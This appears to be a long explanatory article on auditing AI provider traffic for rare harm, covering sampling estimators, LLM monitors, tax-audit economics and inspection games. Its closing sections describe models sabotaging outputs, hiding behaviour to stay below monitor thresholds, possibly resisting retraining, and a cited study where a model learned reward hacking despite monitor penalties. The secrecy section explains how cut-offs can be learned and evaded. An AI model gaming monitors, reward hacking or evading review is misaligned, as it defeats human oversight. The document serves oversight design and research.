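The provider can estimate the overall share of harmful outputs more precisely, with the same number of reviews, by sorting traffic into groups by risk score and drawing a separate random sample from each. It then estimates the harmful share in each group and averages the results, weighted by group size. Choi and colleagues stress that the scores don't need to be accurate. A badly calibrated score is good enough if it puts outputs with different rates of harm into different groups, and random selection within each group keeps the overall estimate unbiased.

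The researchers tested this on questions whose answers they already knew. GPT-5.5 answered up to 8,000 multiple-choice questions, stating its confidence each time, and got 80.5% right. The researchers then grouped the answers by confidence and simulated checking only some of them, repeating the sampling 5,000 times. With 200 checks, dividing them equally among the groups gave a typical error of 4.6 percentage points in the estimated accuracy, while dividing them in proportion to group size gave 2.5 points. A plain random sample of 200 would have an error of about 2.8 points, so equal division was worse than not grouping the answers at all. Most answers were in one or two groups, and equal division spent too many checks on the nearly empty ones.

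The most accurate division is called Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. It makes the sample from group j proportional to

$$N_j S_j, \qquad S_j = \sqrt{\theta_j(1-\theta_j)}$$

where N is the number of outputs in the group, θ is the share that are harmful, and S measures how much the outputs differ from one another. A group in which everything is harmless needs no reviews, however large it is. In the GPT-5.5 test, Neyman allocation barely improved on proportional division, with an error of 2.4 points.

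Rare harm makes a much bigger difference. When θ is tiny, N times S is close to the square root of N times the number of harmful outputs in the group. Take the probe that catches 90 of the 100 harmful outputs in its top 1% of traffic, 7 more in the next 4%, and leaves 3 in the rest. This is how each method would divide 100 reviews:

| Group | Outputs | Harmful | Reviews in proportion to size | Neyman allocation |
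|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 100,000 | 90 | 1 | 30 |
| Next 4% | 400,000 | 7 | 4 | 17 |
| The rest | 9,500,000 | 3 | 95 | 53 |

With proportional division, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is about 3,160 harmful outputs, the same as for a plain random sample. With Neyman allocation, it is about 1,000. The provider would need ten times as many plain random reviews to match that. Dividing the reviews equally among the three groups, which did worst in the GPT-5.5 test, is nearly as good here, with an error of 1,100. But even an error of 1,000 is ten times the number the provider wants to estimate.

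Neyman allocation depends on the rates the audit is meant to estimate. Choi and colleagues suggest reviewing a pilot sample of ten outputs from each group, then sending the remaining reviews where the pilot shows the most variation. To keep a group from appearing uniform by chance, they add half a case to the count and one to the sample size. In the provider's traffic, the pilot would almost always find no cases in any group. Every group would then get the same estimated rate, 0.5/11 or 4.5%, and the method would assign reviews in proportion to group size, so the pilot would not help. The provider would do better to base its initial estimates on its monitor's scores and the cases it has already found.

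If outputs in some groups take longer to review, each group's share of reviews is also divided by the square root of the time each review takes. For example, agent runs that take four times as long to read as replies would get half as many reviews as they would if both took the same time.

### Letting a language model read the sample first

The provider can make the random sample far larger if a language model reads it first and people review only the outputs the model flags. Survey statisticians call this two-phase sampling, or double sampling.

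Suppose the probe misses 50 harmful outputs a day, somewhere in the 9.9 million it doesn't flag. The provider sends a random 5% of that unflagged traffic, or 495,000 outputs, to a language model with a recall of 80%. (OpenAI's monitoring also uses a 5% sample.) On average, the sample contains 2.5 of the missed outputs, the language model flags 2 of them, and reviewers confirm both. Each find counts for 20 outputs because of the 5% sampling rate. That gives 40, and dividing by the recall of 0.8 recovers the 50:

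$$\hat H_{\text{missed}} = \frac{\text{confirmed finds}}{\text{sampling rate} \times \text{recall}} = \frac{2}{0.05 \times 0.8} = 50$$

On one chip, the 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples would read the sample in about 2.2 hours.

One day's estimate is still rough. Each find adds 25 to it, so one find gives an estimate of 25 and four give 100. On 13% of days, reviewers find none and the estimate is zero. If the probe keeps missing 50 harmful outputs a day, the standard error is about 35 for a single day but only about 6 for the average over a month. By then the reviewers will also have confirmed about 60 harmful outputs that the probe missed, which the provider can use to retrain the probe.

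The number of human reviews this takes depends on how often the language model flags harmless outputs. If it flags 0.01% of them, reviewers get about 50 false alarms a day along with the 2 real cases. By comparison, people who read 50 unflagged outputs a day at random would find a harmful one about every 11 years. But if the language model flags 0.1% of harmless outputs, the false alarms alone come to 495 a day, and the audit uses the entire review budget.

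In that case the provider could have people read a random fifth of the language model's flags. It would get the same result with a fifth of the computation by sending the language model 1% of unflagged traffic instead of 5% and having people read every flag. Either way, reviewers would find about 12 harmful outputs a month, with a standard error of 14 on the monthly average. The provider could also keep the 5% sample and raise the language model's threshold until it flags only about 100 outputs a day. This is better if the higher threshold still catches more than a fifth of the harmful outputs that the old one caught, which seems likely for a decent monitor.

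### Why the language model's recall matters

Collecting more data reduces the sampling error, but it doesn't correct the error from using the wrong recall. If the language model catches 40% of what the probe misses, the audit finds one case a day, and a provider that assumes a recall of 0.8 will estimate 25 missed outputs instead of 50. Reviewers' mistakes also make the estimate too low. If the language model's recall is 0.8 but reviewers recognise only 60% of the harmful outputs they read, the combined recall is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and a provider that still divides by 0.8 will estimate 30 missed outputs instead of 50.

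The provider could measure the language model's recall with harmful examples it already has. If the model catches 40 out of 50 examples, its recall is 80% with a standard error of almost 6 percentage points. That adds an error of about 3.5 to the estimate of 50, which would be about twice the sampling error after a year of daily audits. Choi and colleagues describe the same limit for automated judges in general, where extra judgements by the machine can't remove the uncertainty about how often it is wrong.

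Known examples are also probably too easy. The audit depends on the language model's recall on harmful outputs that the probe missed, and those may be hard for both monitors to detect. Checking this directly would require people to read a random sample of what the language model cleared, and the rule of three would apply again. The uncorrected figure of 40 is therefore useful on its own. If reviewers confirm every find, it estimates how much of the missed harm the language model can detect, and the true number is likely to be higher.

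Could the provider skip the human confirmation and correct for false alarms with arithmetic? If the language model flags a share q of the sample, with recall r and false-positive rate f, then

$$\theta = \frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

Choi and colleagues use this correction to estimate how many of a model's answers are right, and the same formula works for harm. When harm is rare, though, the formula needs a very precise value for the false-positive rate, f. If f is 0.1%, the language model would flag about 497 of the 495,000 outputs, 2 of them harmful. Each false alarm beyond the expected 495 would add 25 to the estimate, so five extra would raise it from 50 missed outputs to 175. Measuring f to within a thousandth of a percentage point would take about 10 million harmless examples with reliable labels.

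The correction often fails to save human work even when the thing being measured is common. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge each other's answers, making 56 pairs on each of two benchmarks. For each pair, they compared the number of human labels needed to measure the judge's error rates with the number needed to check answers directly. Using the judge saved labels in 6 of the 56 pairs on the text benchmark and in none on the image benchmark. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking answers directly. GPT-5.5 gets most questions right, so a judge that accepts nearly every answer will look accurate even though it barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

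These comparisons assume that the labels are divided ideally, and they exclude the work of finding enough wrong answers to test the judge. In the provider's two-phase audit, people confirm every flag that is counted, so only the recall needs correcting.

### Using predictions to reduce the number of labels

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine a few human labels with a large number of machine scores. It starts from the average machine score over all N outputs, then corrects it using a random sample of n outputs that people have also labelled. If f is the machine's score for an output and y is the human label, the estimate is

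$$\hat\theta = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i-\lambda f_i\right)$$

With λ = 1, the estimate counts the machine's scores in full, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. Suppose a machine rates 12% of 10,000 answers as wrong. People check 200 of them at random and find 13% wrong, while the machine rated 10% of the same 200 as wrong. With λ = 1, the estimate is 12% + (13% − 10%) = 15%. The more closely the machine's scores track the human labels, the less the differences between them vary, and the fewer human labels the correction needs.

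*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* builds on this method to divide human labels among many tasks. A task is hard if people's answers still vary a lot after the correction. After each label, the paper's method updates its estimate of how hard every task is, then assigns the next label to the task where another one might reduce the error most for its cost. It uses an optimistic estimate of that reduction so that it doesn't neglect a task because a few early labels happened to make it look easy.

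On synthetic data, the method needed up to 22.7% fewer human labels than dividing labels equally among tasks to reach the same error. On a real survey with 68 questions and more than 2,000 respondents, it saved at most 4.5%. At those rates, a provider doing 100 random reviews a day would save up to about 23 reviews or only 4 or 5. The gain depends on how unequal the tasks are. In the survey, the hardest question had about ten times the remaining variance of the easiest. But the ideal number of labels is proportional to the square root of that variance, so the hardest question would get only about three times as many labels if both were equally important and cost the same to label. In constructed scenarios where tasks differed greatly in importance, cost and difficulty all at once, errors were up to 40% lower than with equal division.

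These methods suit a provider that wants to know, for example, how often its models give wrong answers in each of 20 languages. They help much less with measuring rare harm. Suppose the monitor gives half of the 100 harmful outputs a score of 1 and every other output a score of 0. Prediction-powered inference with 100 random reviews would lower the standard error from about 3,160 harmful outputs to 2,240. The remaining error comes from the harmful outputs the monitor missed, because a random sample of 100 almost never includes one.

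### Searching for rare cases

Other tools are designed to find rare cases. OpenAI uses one called LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) to pick out valuable data for safety evaluations. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. LASER combines reasoning models with logistic classifiers, which work much like linear probes.

A targeted search will usually find more harmful outputs per review than a random sample, and the provider can use them to train and test its monitors. But the provider can't tell from these outputs how many remain unless it knows each output's chance of being selected. Without that information, a provider that finds 30 cases of sabotage can't tell whether the traffic contains 31 or 3,000.

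Importance sampling selects outputs more often where harm is likely and keeps track of each output's chance of being selected. It then gives the outputs it oversampled less weight to compensate, as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator does. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the probability that a model will respond harmfully to a given query, since repeatedly sampling the model's responses could take far too long.

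### Catching tax evasion and measuring it

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has faced the same conflict between catching wrongdoing and measuring it. Traditionally, it audits the tax returns most likely to be wrong, to recover money, and also audits a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, stratified by income and tax credits, almost line by line. The IRS uses the random audits to estimate the "tax gap", the total amount that people underreport, and to train the risk model that helps choose some of its targeted audits. It doesn't use the results of targeted audits for either purpose, which avoids the selective labels problem but discards a lot of information.

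Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the IRS to test whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. They used the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as a small population in which the right answer for every return was known. Each method could select 600 of more than 10,000 returns a year, and the results became available a year later. The selections in the first two years were random. The researchers ran every method on 20 subsets of the data.

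Their own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, makes riskier returns more likely to get an audit without making any return's chance zero. A model first predicts the amount r that an audit of each return would recover. The method then converts the prediction into a weight:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(r-\kappa)}}$$

Here κ is the 600th-highest prediction. The method sorts returns with similar weights into groups, picks a group with probability proportional to its average weight, and then picks a return at random from that group. It can also reserve some audits for the returns with the highest predictions. When α is near zero, all returns have nearly the same chance of being audited, and raising α concentrates audits on returns with higher predictions. Because the method sets each return's chance of selection, it can use Horvitz–Thompson weights to estimate the tax gap.

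The table compares it with simpler methods. Bias is how far the estimates were from the truth on average, and spread is how much they varied between runs.

| Method | Tax recovered | Bias | Spread | Audits that recovered under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus some random audits, estimate from the model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
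| Same audits, estimate from the random ones only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, set for steadier estimates | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Always auditing the returns with the highest predictions recovered the most money, but its estimates of the tax gap were off by 16%, an example of the selective labels problem in real data. The estimates also varied little, so they would have looked reliable. Adding a small share of random audits reduced the bias to 6%. Adaptive Bin Sampling almost eliminated the bias and recovered about 5% less money than always auditing the highest predictions, a difference within the margin of error. Its estimates varied about twice as much as those from purely random audits, or 1.7 times as much with the steadier setting.

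The setup may have favored the greedy method. It started with two years of random audits and chose from a small, varied sample, so its data included many kinds of return without deliberate exploration. Henderson and colleagues warn that this incidental variety might not be enough in a larger population.

Random selection also burdens the people selected. More than half of the random audits recovered less than $200, and the researchers cite evidence that fruitless audits can make people less compliant afterwards. In nearly every random review by the provider, a stranger would likewise read a harmless conversation. In the tax data, the methods that recovered more money also tended to select people with higher incomes, so the choice of method affected who bore the burden.

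The two settings differ most in how common the problem is. Nearly half of random tax audits recover at least $200, so 600 of them provide about 280 useful cases. With 600 random reviews of its own traffic, the provider would have a 0.6% chance of finding one harmful output. The provider can still borrow the idea of making riskier cases more likely to be selected, if it applies the idea to the language model's sample instead of the human reviews.

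Suppose that 35 of the 50 harmful outputs the probe misses are among the 400,000 unflagged outputs with the highest scores, and the other 15 are among the remaining 9.5 million. The provider could send the language model half of the first group and 3.1% of the second, which takes about as many calls as sending 5% of both. The audit would find about 14 harmful outputs a day instead of 2, and the standard error of the daily estimate of missed harmful outputs would fall from 35 to 25. Reviewers would probably have more false alarms to read, since the language model is also more likely to flag harmless outputs that score just below the probe's threshold.

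## What changes when the audited party can respond to the rule?

So far, the provider's traffic has contained 100 harmful outputs a day whatever rule it used to choose reviews. But people who know about a rule may change what they do. A scammer who expects a review may give up or switch to something reviewers don't check. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in taxation, where taxpayers know their income but the tax agency has to pay for an audit to learn it.

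### Tax evasion as a gamble

In 1972, the economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo described tax evasion as a bet. A taxpayer chooses how much income to hide, knowing that the tax agency might discover it. Sandmo, in *An Evasive Topic*, a later review of this work, gives the condition under which it pays to hide at least a little:

$$t > p\,\theta$$

Here t is the tax rate, p is the chance that the agency discovers hidden income, and θ is the penalty rate, which the taxpayer then pays on that income instead of t. If the penalty rate is twice the tax rate, evasion pays on average whenever the chance of discovery is below one half. People who dislike risk will hide less, but they will still hide some income, because hiding a small enough amount carries almost no risk.

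*Tax Compliance* (Andreoni, Erard and Feinstein, 1998) reports that the IRS audited only 0.8% of individual returns in 1990. When the IRS checked a random sample of returns for 1988, 53% of households had paid the right amount and 7% had paid too much. Taken literally, the model of tax evasion predicts that nearly everyone would cheat when audits are this rare.

Sandmo suggests several reasons for this. People may overestimate the chance of discovery. Employers often report wages directly to the tax agency, which makes hiding them pointless. Some people also fear the shame of exposure or would feel guilty about cheating. In the model, guilt works like an extra tax on evasion, so a person may stay honest even when cheating would save money on average.

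### An inspection game

Allingham and Sandmo treat the chance of discovery as fixed. In an inspection game, the auditor chooses it, and each side responds to the other. Suppose a violation brings a gain g if nobody checks and a penalty f if somebody does. An audit costs c, and if there was a violation, it averts a loss L. With g = 1, f = 9, c = 20 and L = 20,000, the possible results are:

| | Auditor checks | Auditor doesn't check |
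|---|---|---|
| Other party violates | Violator loses 9, auditor pays 20 | Violator gains 1, auditor loses 20,000 |
| Other party complies | Auditor pays 20 | No gain or loss |

Neither side can settle on a single choice. If the auditor always checked, the other party would comply, and the checks would waste money. If the auditor then stopped checking, the other party would again benefit from violations. In the only stable outcome, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options.

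Let a be the probability of an audit. The violator is indifferent when the expected gain from a violation is zero:

$$(1-a)\,g - a f = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = \frac{g}{g+f} = \frac{1}{10}$$

Let v be the probability of a violation. The auditor is indifferent when an audit averts as much loss, on average, as it costs:

$$v L = c \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = \frac{c}{L} = \frac{20}{20{,}000} = 0.1\%$$

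Each side's probability depends on the other side's payoffs, so raising the penalty from 9 to 99 lowers the audit rate from 10% to 1% but leaves the violation rate at 0.1%. Halving the cost of an audit halves the violation rate but leaves the audit rate at 10%. Caltech's *The Tax Compliance* (1986), a magazine article on similar models of the tax system, reports that the share of people willing to cheat may not affect the overall rate of cheating. In this example, if only half of all outputs came from potential violators, those violators would violate 0.2% of the time, and the overall rate would still be 0.1%.

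### Five hundred reviews for 10 million outputs

Auditing 10% of outputs would mean a million reviews a day, but the provider can do only 500, or one for every 20,000 outputs. Random reviews at that rate deter violations only if the penalty is about 20,000 times the gain. A penalty of 9 times the gain would deter almost nobody, because violators would still keep 99.95% of the gain on average.

In theory, very harsh penalties could make up for rare audits. According to Caltech, early economic models implied that an efficient tax system would torture and hang cheats, because few people would then risk cheating. Moral and legal objections aside, reviewers' mistakes would rule this out. If reviewers wrongly judged 1% of harmless outputs to be violations, 500 random reviews a day would penalize about five innocent users.

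The provider can instead use its monitors to direct reviews to likely violations. The table uses the probe and the two-stage cascade from the earlier examples, and assumes that reviewers recognise every violation they read.

| How the provider chooses what people read | Chance that they read a given violation | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all traffic | 0.005% | 20,000 |
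| At random from the probe's flags | 0.45% | 220 |
| Everything the cascade passes on | 81% | 0.23 |

If reviewers recognise only 60% of the violations they read, the last probability falls to 49%, and the penalty has to be slightly larger than the gain. That is still a realistic penalty, such as losing an account worth more than one successful scam.

But this works only while violations are rare. Suppose users hear that the reviewers are overwhelmed, and violations rise from 100 to 10,000 a day. The cascade would pass on 8,100 violations and 400 false alarms, and reviewers could read only 500 of these 8,500. If they chose at random, each violation would have about a 5% chance of being caught, and a penalty of 9 times the gain would no longer deter anyone. With fewer than about 4,500 violations a day, the risk of the penalty still outweighs the gain, so violations should become rarer, but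 above that number they are worth the risk and attract more.

When a tax agency can audit only a limited share of returns, each person who cheats makes cheating safer for everyone else. Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde call this a "congestion" effect in *A Model of Tax Compliance with Budget-Constrained Auditors* (1984). For some budgets and audit rules, either widespread honesty or widespread cheating can persist. The outlook is worse if the agency also chooses its audits purely to maximise revenue, because it then has no reason to audit an honest population. In that case, they find, a budget too small for the audits the agency wants generally leads everyone who could gain from cheating to cheat.

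### Cut-offs or random audits?

Theorists have reached different conclusions about which reports to audit, largely because they gave the auditor different options.

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) considers two parties who can be read as an investor and a firm. Only the firm knows how much its project earned, and the investor can learn this only through a costly audit. If the repayment depended on earnings that nobody checked, the firm would always report the earnings that required the smallest repayment. So the firm must owe a fixed sum when there is no audit. It pays less only if its earnings fall below a cut-off and it submits to an audit. This contract is roughly a bond, with bankruptcy as the audit.

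In Townsend's basic model, a report is either certain to be audited or certain not to be. A later part of the paper allows random audits and shows that they can be better for both sides. Suppose a firm would gain 10 by hiding earnings if it were not audited and lose 30 if it were. Auditing a random quarter of the reports of low earnings would be just enough to deter lying, since 10/(10 + 30) = 25%, and would cost three quarters less than auditing all of them. Townsend adds that if penalties could be severe enough, audits could become extremely rare.

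*Income Tax Compliance in a Principal-Agent Framework* (Reinganum and Wilde, 1985) compares random audits with a rule that audits everyone who reports an income below a cut-off and nobody who reports more. The cut-off rule always does at least as well, and when taxes and fines are fixed sums, it is also the cheapest way to get people to report truthfully. These results seem to support the opposite conclusion, but the random audits in this comparison are chosen without using reported income, which is useful information.

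In *Samurai Accountant*, Border and Sobel (1987) let the auditor use that information and choose payments and audit probabilities together. The most efficient schemes audit at random, with lower probability as reported wealth rises, and pay rebates after audits. According to Caltech, the rebates go to people whom an audit shows to be honest. Border doubted that any legislature would accept this, partly because honest people whom the agency didn't audit would get no rebate.

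Other assumptions lead to a mixture of the two. Andreoni and colleagues describe a tax agency that can set audit probabilities but not taxes or penalties. If people are indifferent to risk and both taxes and penalties are proportional, the best rule is usually to audit reports below a cut-off at random and never audit those above it. (It also depends on how incomes are distributed.) For a penalty of q dollars on top of each dollar of evaded tax, the audit rate below the cut-off is

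$$\frac{1}{1+q}$$

This is the same formula as in the inspection game, with a gain of 1 and a penalty of q. The agency would have to audit 83% of reports below the cut-off at the usual US civil penalty of 20%, and 57% at the 75% penalty for fraud.

People with incomes above the cut-off report exactly the cut-off. With a 30% tax and a cut-off of $40,000, someone who earns $100,000 would save $18,000 with no risk of an audit. The agency accepts this loss because it can't afford enough audits to deter everyone. If it spread the same number of audits over more reports, they would deter nobody, and people at every income would report as little as possible.

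The provider faces a similar choice with random reviews. If deterrence takes a 10% audit rate, 500 reviews a day can protect only 5,000 outputs. The provider would do better to concentrate them on a group such as the agents with access to a power company's systems than to spread them over all its traffic. But people are less predictable in practice than in this model, and most dislike risk, so a lower rate might still deter some. Andreoni and colleagues note that theorists had not found the best rule for that case.

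### Announcing the rule and keeping to it

These rules work only if the auditor commits to them by announcing them first and then following them. Following them is hard. According to Caltech, a cut-off rule audits only people who have no reason to lie, so the audits bring in no extra money. An agency will be tempted to cancel them, but if it does, people with high incomes will start reporting very low ones.

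In the inspection game, the auditor does much better if it can commit to an audit rate. Without commitment, its losses average 20 per output, with 2 from audits and 18 from violations that nobody catches. If it could credibly promise to check slightly more than 10% of outputs, violations would stop and its losses would fall to just over 2. A provider can easily lose this benefit. If reviewers find no violations in a year of random checks, a manager may conclude that the checks are useless and move the staff elsewhere. To make the promise more credible, the provider could set aside a fixed number of random reviews and publish how many it completed.

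*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models a hospital that wants to stop employees from looking at patients' records without good reason. The hospital announces, and commits to, how likely it is to audit each record and how severe the punishment will be. An employee then chooses which record to open, if any. The hospital does better with this commitment than in any equilibrium without it.

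Suppose the hospital can audit one of two records. An employee gains 3 from looking at a celebrity's record or 1 from looking at a neighbour's if that record isn't audited, and loses 1 if it is. The hospital's best defence is to make both records equally attractive by auditing the celebrity's with probability 2/3 and the neighbour's with probability 1/3. The employee still expects to gain 1/3 from either, so will open one. If the hospital raises the punishment to 2 and changes the probabilities to 5/8 and 3/8, the employee expects to lose 1/8 either way and leaves both alone. In this example, any punishment above about 1.73 is enough to deter the employee if the hospital sets the probabilities to match.

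Blocki and colleagues also account for the harm that punishment does to the hospital, since staff who work in fear may be less productive. A provider that closes accounts over small violations would similarly drive away legitimate users, such as security researchers whose work looks suspicious.

*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several auditors who can each check only some of the targets, such as managers who audit only their own staff. This matters when violators can choose their target. If only three of the provider's reviewers understand chemistry, having many who can judge scams will not deter someone who wants help with a poison.

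Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, consider people who claim benefits that vary in value. The audit rate that leaves a false claim with an expected value of u is

$$\frac{\text{payment}-u}{\text{penalty}}$$

Suppose the penalty for any false claim is $400. Auditing 12.5% of claims for a $100 payment and 62.5% of claims for a $300 payment would reduce the expected value of a false claim to $50. People entitled to more than $50 would then tell the truth, while those entitled to less would still lie. Das and colleagues also ask whether the auditor should wait to see all the claims before setting the audit rates. Under their assumptions, which include that no single claim noticeably changes the overall pattern, waiting is no better than announcing the rates beforehand.

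### What secrecy adds

Blocki and colleagues argue that an audit system, like a good encryption method, should work even when everyone knows how it works. The IRS keeps its formula for scoring tax returns secret. A provider can publish part of its rule and keep the rest secret. For example, it can announce that it will audit 10% of agent runs of a certain kind without revealing which ones.

Secrecy is most useful when the rule has a cut-off. Suppose reviewers read every output that scores above 0.8, and a user can predict the scores. If the user knows the cut-off, an output that scores 0.79 will escape review. If the user knows only that the cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9, that output has a 72.5% chance of review. To keep that chance below 10%, the user would have to stay under 0.54, which may leave little room for a useful attack.

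A fixed secret cut-off stops protecting the audit once somebody leaks it or works it out by trial and error. The provider could get the same protection by publishing the range and secretly drawing a new cut-off from it each day. Knowing yesterday's cut-off would then not help anyone predict today's. However, the number of outputs to review would vary from day to day.

Secrecy can also weaken deterrence. Nobody can check whether an auditor has followed a secret rule, so the auditor's commitment to it is less credible. People who underestimate the risk of an audit will also keep underestimating it. If people overestimate the risk, as Sandmo suggests some taxpayers do, the auditor has more reason to keep the rule secret.

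The auditor also has to consider who supplies the information the rule uses. Hämäläinen, Ferraz and Castillo Ramos (2026), in *Optimal Hybrid Tax Enforcement*, study a tax agency that sets different audit cut-offs for different kinds of business activity, which firms classify themselves. Suppose the agency audits research firms that report profits below one cut-off and ordinary firms that report profits below a higher one. An ordinary firm can then call its activities research and report a profit just high enough to avoid an audit. To prevent this, the agency has to check the classification of every report that escapes a profit audit only because of its category. Without these checks, the agency can do worse by using the classifications than by ignoring them.

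A provider would run into the same trouble if it reviewed fewer outputs from users who said they were security researchers, because attackers would say so too. Unless the provider paid to check those users' credentials, it would do better to treat everyone alike. Hämäläinen and colleagues also suggest a warning sign. Under their best policy, firms cluster at the profit cut-offs but don't crowd into the favoured category. If the number of self-described security researchers jumps after the provider announces its rule, the checks are probably too weak.

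### Do audits deter people in practice?

Tax audits seem to deter people from misreporting, though not always. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2023) finds that the deterrent effect is broadly similar across income groups. With this effect included, audits of people in the top 10% by income bring in $12 for every $1 they cost. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) finds that people generally report their taxes much more honestly after a face-to-face audit. Audits by mail are cheaper but sometimes make people less honest. An automated warning from a provider may therefore not have the same effect as contact from a person.

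Removing the opportunity to cheat may work better than threatening punishment. Andreoni and colleagues estimate that banks, employers and others report about three quarters of US taxable income to the IRS. In the random audits for 1988, taxpayers had understated their taxes by $289 on average. The average was $827 for people with income from their own unincorporated businesses and $1,058 for people with farm income, which nobody else reports. Louis Wilde, one of the Caltech economists, concluded that the government should change the system instead of fine-tuning its audits.

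The provider has similar options for agents. Software can compare every agent's account of its work with a log of the commands it ran, which would expose almost every false account. The provider can also withhold passwords that an agent doesn't need. Neither measure uses up human reviews.

### What would count as a penalty for a model?

The economic theory applies fairly directly to misuse, because a person decides whether to take the risk. The provider can close the person's account or report a crime to the police, though losing an account may be a small penalty if a new one costs $20. When an agent follows an instruction planted in a web page, the person to deter is whoever planted it, and the provider may never identify them. Threats also don't prevent an agent's accidental mistakes.

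It is less clear whether the theory applies to a model that breaks rules without anyone asking it to. One difficulty is finding a penalty. Stopping the agent and undoing its work removes the gain from the violation, g, but adds no further loss, so the penalty f is 0 and the audit rate needed for deterrence is g/(g + 0), or 100%. The rate is lower if stopping the agent also prevents it from achieving another goal. If the model values finishing its main task five times as much as the forbidden gain, losing that task is a penalty of 5g, and the required audit rate falls to about 17%.

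Retraining or replacing the model, though it may seem a heavier penalty, deters only a model that gives weight to what happens after the current task. A developer might not want to build such a model, because one that avoids violations to escape retraining also has a reason to resist retraining that it needs for other purposes.

Deterrence also depends on what the model expects. Taxpayers hear about audits from the news and each other, while a model's expectations come from its training and its context. The provider could state the audit rate in the agent's instructions, but the model might not believe the figure or take it into account. Copies of the same model are also likely to respond more alike than taxpayers do. If the stated rate is slightly too low, thousands of copies could start violating the rule at once, and violations would quickly pass the tipping point.

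The comparison with taxpayers still has some merit. A model that plans ahead may well weigh the risk of discovery when it chooses between two ways of finishing a task, and may even do so more consistently than a taxpayer. If training rewards whatever escapes detection, it can also produce behaviour that looks like a response to audits without any such calculation. In either case, the advice to protect the most tempting targets more heavily would be useful.

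Sandmo's point about conscience may carry over better than the point about penalties. Let b be the strength of a model's reluctance to break a rule, measured in the same units as the gain. It would break the rule only if

$$(1-a)\,g - a f > b$$

If b is larger than g, the model follows the rule even when nobody checks. Safety training tries to create this kind of reluctance. With 500 reviews for 10 million outputs, a model that behaves well across all its traffic probably does so for reasons other than the risk of an audit. But the provider can't observe b directly, and b may be large in familiar situations and small in new ones.

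### Learning from a violation

Catching a violation is probably worth more for what it teaches the provider than for its deterrent effect on the model. Suppose a model sabotages 40 outputs a day, and each has an independent 5% chance that a reviewer will read it and recognise the problem. With a penalty of 9 times the gain, 5% is only half the rate needed for deterrence. But the chance of catching at least one case on the first day is

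$$1-0.95^{40} \approx 87\%$$

One confirmed case gives the provider a reason to search for others, limit what the model can do, or withdraw it. If this stops the sabotage, it prevents 1,200 sabotaged outputs over the next 30 days, while reviewers would catch only about 60 in that time. A tax agency gains much less from a single case, because catching one cheat reveals little about other taxpayers and does nothing to change them. The provider's 10 million outputs, however, may all come from a few models that it can alter.

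Deterring people and learning about a model call for different reviews. To deter people, the provider should announce a high audit rate for a small group of outputs, and it has succeeded if the audits find nothing. To learn about a model, the provider should also sample the rest of the model's traffic, where finding nothing proves much less. If reviewers find a problem, the provider has to retrain the model carefully, because the training could teach it to avoid detection instead of harm.

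## Could a model learn to keep its scores below the threshold?

A model's risk scores can fall even if its behaviour hasn't improved. This can happen when training rewards low-scoring outputs, when developers use the scores to choose training data or model versions, or when the model hides what it does because it expects someone to check.

The scores wouldn't need to fall far. The provider's reviewers read only the top 0.005% of outputs, so a harmful output escapes them if it looks slightly less suspicious than that. Suppose harmful and harmless scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and the threshold flags 0.005% of harmless outputs. The number of harmful outputs the monitor catches then depends on the gap between the two averages:

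| Gap between the averages | AUROC | Harmful outputs caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 0.998 | 54 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.983 | 19 |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.921 | 3 |

A loss of one standard deviation barely changes the AUROC but lets through most of the harmful outputs the monitor used to catch.

### Training that rewards low scores

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times and an automatic grader rewards the better attempts. If the reward also penalises high scores from a monitor, training favours whatever lowers those scores. The model may behave better, or it may continue the same behaviour in a form the monitor misses, which weakens the monitor's signal. This can happen even if the model doesn't know the monitor exists. Of the three routes, this one has the most direct experimental evidence.

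In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on coding problems with a grader that could give full marks for cheating. Without a monitor, the model learned to cheat in all ten training runs. The researchers then subtracted points whenever a monitor flagged an attempt. Most runs still ended in cheating, whether the monitor was a probe or a much larger language model.

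The monitors' accuracy before training poorly predicted how well they would work. The researchers also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some correct verdicts. Those that were right 70% or 90% of the time did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. With the 90% version, an honest attempt earned about 1.25 points on average, compared with about 0.8 for cheating. A model can't learn to exploit random mistakes, but a real monitor tends to make the same mistakes repeatedly, and training can reinforce whatever behavior benefits from them.

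The experiment used one 4-billion-parameter model without written reasoning, and the researchers knew exactly which flaw to look for. Larger models and less obvious kinds of harm could give different results.

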